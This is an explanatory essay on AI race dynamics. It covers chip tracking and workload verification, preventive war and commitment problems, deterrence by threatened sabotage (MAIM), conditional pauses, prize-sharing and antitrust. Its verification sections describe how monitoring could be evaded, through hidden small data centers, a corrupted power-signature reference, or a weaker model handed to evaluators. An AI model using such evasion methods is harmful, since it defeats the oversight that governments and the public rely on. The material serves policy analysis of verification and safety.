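Armstrong and colleagues warn about too much information, but Fudenberg and Koh mostly want more of it. The two results are compatible because a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model learns its rival's capability, which it can't change, and can only decide how hard to race, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* learns about a choice that its own behavior can influence.

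Suppose two equally capable teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues have an enmity of 1. They know they are level, so neither takes any precautions, and both get 0. Now suppose they can see each other's precautions and adjust their own until the work is finished. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A team that secretly cut its safety to 0.99 would be certain to win and get 0.99. But if its rival saw the cut and immediately matched it, the team would still have only an even chance of winning, now worth 0.495. Neither team gains by cutting its safety, even though both still know how close the race is.

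Revealing conduct while concealing capability would therefore be useful when rivals are close and hostile. When one side is far ahead, revealing the gap may help too, since a laggard with no hope of catching up has less reason to take risks. Concealing capability completely would also create a problem that doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their firms advance at the same speed, so a firm that is still racing knows that a rival that has stopped can't be ahead. Real companies advance at different speeds, and a company that saw only that its rival had stopped might fear that the rival already had a large lead.

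In practice, evidence that a company is following the rules often also reveals its capabilities. An inspector who counts a company's chips to check that none are training a forbidden model also learns how quickly the company could train one.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals for checking on AI developers begin with chips, because the largest models need so many of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and making sure monitored chips follow the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

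New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data center.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was looking for large sites using public sources, so a government could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million missing chips could fill a hundred sites of that size.

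*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also identifies small secret data centers as a likely way to cheat. Running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so a ban on using AI for certain research would be much harder to verify than a ban on huge training runs. Inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn how the owner uses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Security features inside the chips could log their activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure signals such as power use and compare them with the declared work. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers,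 interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The human methods need the least new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If AI does more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would weaken this check.

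The chip-based methods could provide more detail without revealing a company's models or data, though Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to evade them until researchers solve many remaining problems. They think robust verification will eventually be possible, but when they wrote, much of the equipment did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

Researchers had begun to build parts of it by 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that looks for hidden training in data the chips already report. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world so that inspectors could compare it with the owner's declarations.

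*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows how difficult the next step can be. The method compares a chip's electrical current with a reference recording of the work its owner has declared. It worked when the reference contained every declared task. If one was missing, the monitor gave a false alarm almost continuously while that task ran, and if the reference included training, the monitor could not detect undeclared work. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all received similar scores, so the monitor could detect that something undeclared was running but not identify it. The chip's operator also controls what runs during the reference recording, so a dishonest operator could corrupt the reference.

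*Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, assumes that news of a stop is always true. Ambiguous alarms would be dangerous under a grim trigger, where any detected violation starts a permanent race. If there were a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, two firms that never cheated would have a 45% chance of at least one within five years. They would have to investigate each alarm before responding, which would lengthen the effective monitoring lag.

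Physical inspections can resolve some doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for states that don't trust any technical monitor, which is to disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be very convincing evidence of a stop. However, companies would lose the income from running their existing models, and that income is what makes stopping attractive to the firms in *Racing to Ruin*.

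### Looking inside a company

Chip monitoring can't easily show how capable an unreleased model is or what a company is using it for, so someone with access to the company has to find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats confirming that model evaluations are authentic as a separate goal from locating chips or ruling out large training runs. A company could pass every test by handing over a weaker model than the one its researchers use.

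An outside evaluator can report on a company's conduct without revealing its capabilities better than public disclosure can. It could examine the company's most advanced model and tell competitors only whether the company was keeping to an agreed limit. METR's study of Anthropic already worked partly like this, since METR saw evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published report. But competitors have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and they may doubt it if the company can choose what the evaluator sees or end its access.

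Outside reviews also take time. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's pilot assessment of AI agents that companies were using internally, which covered February and March 2026 and was published on May 19, seven weeks after the period ended. The assessment examined the risk of misaligned agents, not whether companies were keeping to a speed limit. If a pause were reviewed in a similar way, competitors would wait at least as long to learn whether others had complied, unless the evaluator also reported violations as it found them.

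## What happens when rivals expect a front-runner to win?

A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence can speed up, accept defeat, or use force to stop the front-runner while the state is still strong enough to do so. Abraham and colleagues leave the use of force out of their basic model. Strategists call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, and preemptive if the attacker thinks an attack is coming and wants to strike first.

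### Why the front-runner cannot buy peace

War destroys lives and resources, so two states would usually both gain by agreeing to the division a war would have produced instead of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to do this. To get a better deal, states may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the terms later, so the other has no reason to rely on them.

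The commitment problem arises even if neither side is mistaken. Suppose a laggard and a front-runner divide something worth 1 in every period. If the laggard fights now, it loses 0.1 once but secures 0.4 in each period. If it waits, the front-runner can give it everything today, but from tomorrow the front-runner will dominate and have no reason to give it more than 0.05 per period, which is all the laggard could then get by fighting.

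| Later periods | Best the laggard can get by waiting | What it gets by fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

The front-runner can give away only one period's value today, but the laggard's loss of power is permanent. If more than two periods follow, nothing the front-runner can offer today is enough to make up for that loss. When there is no fixed last period, the laggard fights if it values each period at more than two-thirds of the one before.

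Both sides would do better with a binding deal than with war. If war also reduces the front-runner's payoff by 0.1, it gets 6.5 over eleven periods by fighting. A steady 60–40 split would give it 6.6 and the laggard 4.4. But the laggard knows in advance that, from the second period on, the front-runner could cut the laggard's share to 0.05 without provoking a war. Even if the front-runner gave up everything in the first period, it would still have to credibly promise the laggard at least 0.33 in each later period.

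Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary without invading. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

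The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous of the two.

### Large and sudden shifts

How far power has to shift before war becomes rational depends on how much the war would destroy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition for this. Suppose fighting destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning a war is about to jump by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, they fight when

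Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side measures how much the rising power gains from the shift, and the right side measures how much the two powers would save by not fighting.

| Share destroyed by fighting | Jump in the rival's chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 |
| 20% | More than 25 |
| 33% | More than 50 |
| 50% | No jump is large enough |

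If two states start with equal chances, neither state's chance can rise by more than 50 percentage points. In this model, a war between equals would therefore never be worth starting if it destroyed a third or more of what they value, and a nuclear war could easily destroy that much. In a 2025 essay for Perry World House, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state could not test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender would have many ways to adapt. Even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

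If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard can expect much more than 0.05 per period after losing the race. If it got everything today and 0.35 in each later period, waiting would give it 4.5 over eleven periods, more than the 4.3 from fighting. But an attack limited to an AI project might destroy little, as in the first row of the table, and then a modest shift in power could make it worthwhile, provided it stopped the project and did not lead to a wider war.

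The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, a jump of 40 points in one period leads to war, but two steps of 20 points do not, because the rising side can compensate its rival at each step. AI progress that accelerates further AI progress would make more of the shift happen in a single step.

This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument, in the Perry World House collection, that faster AGI development could be stabilizing. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. A shorter period could reduce misjudgment, the first of Fearon's two reasons for war. But it could strengthen the second by giving the front-runner less time to compensate anyone.

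A slow shift can also end in domination. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. The rising state demands a little more in each round, but never enough to make its rival better off fighting. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, a war costs the rival as much as the whole territory is worth in one round, and each round counts for 90% of the one before. The rising state can then take another 1% of the whole territory every round. Starting from an even split, it has everything after 50 rounds, without a war.

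In this model, fighting breaks out only if a small concession makes the other side suddenly stronger, as giving up a mountain pass might. An AI front-runner that advanced in small enough steps might therefore become a singleton without its rivals ever finding the right moment to resist.

### When leaders only think the front-runner will win

A laggard has to decide whether to attack before it knows whether the front-runner will dominate. Suppose there are ten later periods and the front-runner offers nothing extra today. The laggard gets 0.4 today and 0.4 in each later period if nobody dominates, but only 0.05 in each later period if the front-runner does. If it thinks the chance of domination is q, waiting is worth 4.4 − 3.5q on average. Attacking prevents domination but lowers the laggard's total payoff by 0.1, to 4.3, so attacking is better if the chance of domination is above about 3%.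 If attacking lowers the payoff by 2 instead, the chance has to be above about 57%.

A laggard that expects to lose little by using force may therefore attack a project that would never have given anyone control of the world. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who interpret the Iraq War of 2003 as a mistaken attack of this kind. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear program, but he did not. Iraq's denials did little to change that belief, because a government would deny seeking nuclear weapons whether or not it was doing so.

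In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organization, use theories of preventive war to examine the AI race. They set out the variables that push a state toward such a war and consider how each applies to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that AI could make war more likely if people believe it will be powerful. The newsletter warns that explaining to officials how much AI could change the balance of power may help them prepare, but may also persuade them that they must not let a rival develop powerful AI first.

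Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that fear of a rival getting close to a disarming first strike through AGI could lead a state to attack, even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. A front-runner can therefore rely on Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons for protection only if rival leaders accept it.

### Threatening to attack instead of attacking

If a front-runner can foresee that its rivals would see a dangerous build-up and certainly launch a preventive attack to stop it, it has a reason not to start one, because the money would be wasted. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the commitment problem can't explain preventive war without uncertainty about what the rising state is doing.

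*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this kind of deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether its makers kept control of it or lost it, so those states would disable a threatening project before it was finished. Since every major power can expect this, in their view, none should make a bid for dominance.

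Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening devastating retaliation if one uses its weapons. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a rival from finishing its weapon, which requires much less destruction but much better timing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in something like this situation. To make it more stable, they propose measures such as spelling out in advance how a crisis would escalate, keeping data centers away from cities and making AI projects more transparent.

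*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which countries hold AI capabilities down by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. The threat alone might be enough if it led each country to police its own developers. The Allies sabotaged the German nuclear program in the Second World War, and the United States and Israel have sabotaged Iran's. These cases show that states will sabotage a weapons program they fear. They are weaker evidence about AI, because neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Germany was already at war with the saboteurs.

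The AI Futures Project has since proposed a slowdown led by governments. Its new plan, *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9, 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Threatened sabotage could have a narrower role in a plan like this than in MAIM. The agreement would make the limit clear to everyone, and sabotage could penalize a state that broke it.

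### Would the threat work?

Critics responded to MAIM within weeks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney arguing that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such critics that capable states would try to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone endorses it, and good policy can make that temptation less dangerous.

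That reply is strong against someone who hopes governments will ignore the issue, but a government that would be tempted to attack in a crisis can't necessarily deter the front-runner beforehand. For deterrence to work, the front-runner has to know what would trigger an attack, and with AI this is hard to specify. No test score marks the point at which a system confers a decisive strategic advantage. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. If the front-runner wrongly thinks its rivals will tolerate its project, the result could be a war neither side meant to start.

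A written rule could remove some of this doubt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states that members may act against a state trying to build superintelligence, with limited force as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. It notes that similar agreements often leave such things implicit, but says that clarity strengthens deterrence and makes misuse less likely. It also calls for any use of force to stop once the danger is gone. Defenders of MAIM could add that a vague line has some deterrent value too, because a cautious front-runner will stay well away from it, but a front-runner that thinks it is about to win may not be cautious.

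The threat also depends on rivals finding the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be sufficiently able to sabotage it. Small, scattered data centers could escape notice. A small secret project may gain its owner little if the declared projects keep a large lead in chips and methods, but it could be the most powerful in the world if every country has dismantled its advanced chips.

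Another objection is that sabotage only delays the front-runner's dominance, but even a short delay can benefit the laggard. In the ten-period example, suppose an attack lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.1 and delays dominance by one period. If the front-runner offers nothing, the laggard gets 0.9 by waiting and 1.15 by attacking. Attacking every period would bring it 3.4, but only if each attack succeeds, and a front-runner is likely to protect itself better after the first. The United States tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear program, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

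Even when repeated sabotage works, it tempts the laggard to end the contest for good. The laggard loses a total of 1 over ten rounds of sabotage, so it would prefer any single war that settled the contest permanently at a loss of less than 1. Powell describes the same mechanism in ordinary military competition, where a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

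The risk of escalation makes the laggard's threat to attack less credible, but it also makes misjudging that threat more dangerous. Suppose an attack would stop the front-runner, and the laggard loses 0.1 if the attack stays limited but 20 if it starts a wider war. Attacking is then worse for the laggard than accepting certain domination if the chance of a wider war is above 17%. A front-runner that can retaliate may conclude that its rival would never attack. If it is wrong, the two could end up in the war that both considered too terrible to risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favor deterrence over racing, warn that the danger would grow if AI projects became hard to disrupt covertly, because the only remaining threat would be open military attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

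### A front-runner that hurries to escape

Deterrence could even speed up a race, because a front-runner that expects an attack may try to finish before it comes. Suppose the front-runner values a safe victory at 1, staying below the rivals' red line at 0.5, and any failure at 0. If nobody interferes, a careful project is 95% likely to work as intended and a hurried one 70%. The rivals are more likely to catch the careful project because it takes longer.

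| Front-runner's choice | Worth if nobody attacks | Chance of being stopped | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful bid | 0.95 | 60% | 0.38 |
| Hurried bid | 0.70 | 20% | 0.56 |
| Restraint | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |

This threat leads the front-runner to choose the hurried bid instead of the careful one it would choose without any threat. The threat therefore fails to prevent the bid and makes the world more dangerous, because the chance that the front-runner's own work goes wrong rises from 5% to 30%.

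Better detection can reverse this. If the rivals had at least a 29% chance of stopping a hurried bid, restraint would be the front-runner's best choice, provided it expected them to leave a restrained project alone. Suppose they would stop a hurried bid 60% of the time but would also attack a restrained project 40% of the time, perhaps because they couldn't tell it from a bid for dominance. Restraint would then be worth only 0.30, and the front-runner would go back to the careful bid, worth 0.38. A rival that wants its threat to deter therefore has to promise not to attack if the front-runner complies, and that promise is also hard to make credible.

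Mueller lists three other ways the front-runner can try to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding rivals for leaving things as they are. He adds that retaliation is a poor deterrent against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Protecting a project can also provoke the attack that the protection is meant to defeat. If rivals can disrupt a project today but expect it to be invulnerable next year, they have a reason to act this year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles because such defenses might undermine deterrence. MAIM might similarly be stable only if countries leave their most advanced AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Companies trying to protect their models from criminals and spies would find that hard to accept.

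### Several powers, one power or a war

Threats of sabotage are most likely to keep one power from dominating the others when each side can detect a bid for dominance early and interrupt it without starting a larger war, and when a side that holds back can trust that it will be left alone. Power also has to shift slowly enough for the sides to keep adjusting the terms between them.

The threats also have to be mutual. If the front-runner can disrupt everyone else's projects but they can't disrupt its own, sabotage protects its monopoly and helps it become a singleton. A laggard that sees this coming has only a short time to act, and a preventive war is most likely during that time. A dispute over something else could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

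Some researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes an attack attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage over its adversaries. If they were very confident that it would gain the advantage and abuse it, making a believable promise would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. According to the paper, they would more realistically be uncertain on both points. Partial reassurance could then be enough, because it only has to lower the perceived danger below the level at which they would attack. The arithmetic above supports this when a rival's losses from attacking would be large. If those losses are 2, reducing the rival's estimate of the chance of domination from 70% to 50% prevents the war. If they are 0.1, the estimate has to fall below 3%.

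Countries could also make losing less disastrous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favor of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to build up its ability to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that expects to survive with most of its independence even if it loses has less reason to attack the leader. Resilience is less useful against a shared disaster, since a country that can survive a rival's success may not survive the rival losing control of its AI.

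The case for relying on MAIM by itself is weak. Its defenders are probably right that a government convinced it was about to be dominated would consider force. But that government could be mistaken about the danger, and the front-runner might respond to the threat by speeding up. The threat of sabotage is more likely to deter a front-runner if the powers have already agreed on what is forbidden and how to check for it, because the front-runner then knows how to avoid an attack and its rivals have less reason to attack on suspicion.

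## Which agreements change what rivals expect of each other?

An agreement to hold back can give each side better grounds for thinking the other will comply. It can also change what the sides stand to gain and lose, so that they need less confidence in each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

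- high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate
- a large shared upside from mutual cooperation
- low exposure, meaning that cooperating alone costs little
- low advantage, meaning that a company gains little by cheating on a cooperative rival
- a large shared downside if nobody cooperates

Apart from trust, each condition corresponds to one payoff in the game of racing and pausing. If racing alone is worth 2.5, a developer has to be 67% confident that its rival will pause. This falls to 50% if an agreement raises the value of a mutual pause or of pausing alone by 0.5, or lowers the value of racing alone or of a mutual race by 0.5. An agreement can therefore target whichever payoff is easiest to change. Trust may then follow, because a developer has more reason to expect its rival to pause if it knows the rival needs less confidence to do so.

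### Promising to stop if others stop

A developer takes less risk by promising to stop only if its rivals do, because it should never be the only one to stop. Suppose developers A and B can each sign a binding pledge to pause if the other signs. If both sign, both pause and each gets a payoff of 3. If either refuses, both race and each gets 1. Signing can't make a developer worse off, even if racing while the other pauses would be worth 4 and an unconditional pause would be a mistake.

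Without reliable inspection, a developer could sign an agreement and then race in secret. If racing while rivals hold back is worth 4, cheating is the better choice when the chance of escaping notice is above 67%. If it is worth 12 because the winner can dominate everyone, that threshold falls to 18%. Rivals also learn little from an unenforceable pledge, since a developer set on racing could make one too.

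Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that condition can be hard to meet. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company thinks a credible pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

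Including more laboratories in a pause reduces the risk that one outside it will overtake the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead. But each added laboratory can also block the pause by refusing to join. If six laboratories are each 80% likely to join, independently of one another, the chance that all six join is only 26%.

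Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up to one another gradually, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. They also compare two American industry schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, possibly because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

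### Making defeat less costly

Promises to share the gains make pausing less risky, because a developer has less to fear from holding back if it expects to do reasonably well when a rival wins. They also reduce what a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses. If such a promise raises the value of pausing alone to 0.5 and lowers the value of racing alone to 2, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will pause before it is worth pausing too falls from 67% to 33%.

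The best-known version is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that adopts it promises to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily high. If the money goes to the public, the clause makes winning less valuable but doesn't directly compensate the losing company. Tan's version splits the prize between winner and loser.

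In Tan's example with a prize of 100, a player expects a payoff 50 higher from deploying AGI than from letting its rival deploy. If the winner has to give the loser 30% of the prize, the difference falls to 14, and at about 42% it disappears. With a prize of 200, the share would have to be about 46% to eliminate the difference.

A promise to share the prize has to be believable. If the players agree to split the original prize equally, a player that would keep its promise has no reason to deploy first as long as it is at least 67% sure that its rival would too. A player that intends to break the promise still wants to deploy first. Courts might enforce a windfall clause against an ordinary company, but not against one with a decisive strategic advantage, even though the loser most needs the promise kept in that case.

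K. Eric Drexler argues that the gains from advanced AI could be so large that a secure share would be better for almost everyone than a gamble on getting everything. Suppose AI will multiply the world's wealth by 1,000, and two equal powers value each doubling of their wealth the same. They can split the total evenly or fight over it, in which case the loser keeps only what it has now and the winner takes the rest. Sharing would double each power's wealth about ten times, while winning would double it about eleven times. A power should therefore fight only if it is at least 91% sure of winning. If AI only doubled the world's wealth, the threshold would be 63%.

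This argument is strong for leaders who mainly want prosperity, but weaker for those who want to outrank their rivals or use all available resources for a cause. If a leader values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, they should gamble whenever their chance of winning is above about 50%, however much wealth there is in total.

In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A leader that believed this would not have to skip precautions to stay ahead of OpenAI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a completely hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. If the rival credibly gives up, the leader can take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero.

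But a leader would have to trust OpenAI's judgment of which projects qualified for help, and might doubt that a company with billions of dollars invested would stop competing. The promise could even speed up the earlier part of the race, because OpenAI would help whoever got close first. If several laboratories made the same promise, each might claim to be the one that deserved help.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

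Paying a laggard is a poor way to get it to hold back. It can keep a lump sum and continue racing. Installments raise the commitment problem, since the leader can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a deal in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the deal. The laggard also gets technology that the leader has already tested, and can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes.

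Such a deal could also make preventive war less attractive. In the earlier eleven-period example, the laggard fought because it expected only 0.05 in each later period. If shared knowledge kept it strong enough to secure at least 0.39 instead, waiting would be at least as good as fighting, even if it received nothing extra at the start.

Each power in Stafford and Trager's model builds up knowledge over time and benefits from every advance, but some advances cause accidents that harm both. The first to develop "transformative" AI gets an additional prize. When that prize and the benefits of ordinary advances are both large, a deal is possible only if the gap between the powers is moderate. If the laggard is far behind, the leader has little reason to offer anything in return for its restraint. If the laggard is almost level, it may think its chance of winning is too good to give up. Some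 deals survive even if the powers can't perfectly observe each other.

The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only 9 have. They think civilian help was one important reason, along with others such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. Critics worry that this help has also spread weapons technology. That problem could be worse with AI, because a method that trains a better programming assistant may also train a better AI researcher.

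### Joint projects and a fee on cooperation

In a joint project, former rivals share the results, so none of them can win by finishing first. Their staff also work together, which makes it harder for any of them to race ahead in secret. The research organization Forethought compares projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or an international coalition. It also considers treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, on the model of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium.

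A joint project fails if a member can learn everything and then leave to build its own system. Joint control of the chips and the finished models would make this harder. A coalition of allies may also look to outside countries like a bid for dominance, and give them a reason to race.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a "matchmaker" that would help laboratories share data, computing power and some research results. Because this sharing would speed up AI development, the matchmaker would charge a Pigouvian fee, a fee equal to the harm an activity does to others, and spend the money on research into keeping AI under control.

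Suppose two laboratories would gain 20 in total by cooperating, but arranging the deal themselves would cost 24. If the matchmaker arranges it for a fee of 10, each laboratory gains 5. Once they know each other, each could save 5 by making the next deal privately. But if the matchmaker would then exclude them, each would lose 5 on every later deal, so they would do better to keep paying. If the added danger were worth 30, however, the correct fee would exceed the gain of 20, and the matchmaker would have no customers and no money for research.

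Kapelko proves that enough safety research closes Tan's "suicide region", the range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, if the loser gets some share of the prize. With Tan's original numbers and a 10% share for the loser, the region closes only when a system is at least 99.4% likely to be safe. If the winner takes everything, the region never closes completely. Some of the funded research may also make AI more capable, and if that effect is strong enough, expanding the matchmaker doesn't help.

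This is the least convincing of these arrangements for slowing a race. The laboratories share resources and a safety budget, but none of them promises to wait, so a developer has little new reason to expect restraint from its rivals. The fee might also come too late, since AI could become valuable enough to deploy before the research makes it safe.

### Competition law

Antitrust law may prevent companies from making the promises that rivals would find most convincing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a joint pause could be one of these because it resembles an agreement between competitors to limit output.

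The legal risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a laboratory whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low. A formal agreement is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties help rivals trust a pause, but they also help a court establish that an illegal agreement exists.

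Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would harm outsiders, but a company could face years of litigation before finding out, and triple damages if it lost.

Lawyers disagree about the antitrust risk of agreeing to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent catastrophes. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasized common safety procedures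 and let delays follow from those.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do more than the law required. AI laboratories that agreed on a low safety standard would clearly risk similar penalties, but the case is weaker evidence that they would be penalized for agreeing to a pause meant to improve safety.

American officials were skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies in 2026. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both an exemption and new regulations. In his view, they want barriers against new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then head of the antitrust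 division, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't clearly cover agreements about the speed of development or release dates.

In November 2026, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* reported a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers had coordinated to slow progress. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can reduce trust, because each developer may expect its rivals' lawyers to recommend withdrawing from a pact.

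Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires all developers to stop at certain danger levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also give each developer a better reason to expect the others to stop. But a national law binds only developers under its jurisdiction, so foreign rivals would have to accept similar rules.

### An agreed singleton or several powers

A joint project that includes every major power might become a singleton, while an agreement that trades knowledge for restraint leaves several powers in place. An agreed singleton would have no equal to race against and could apply the same safety standards everywhere. There would also be fewer chances to build a disastrous system. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23%.

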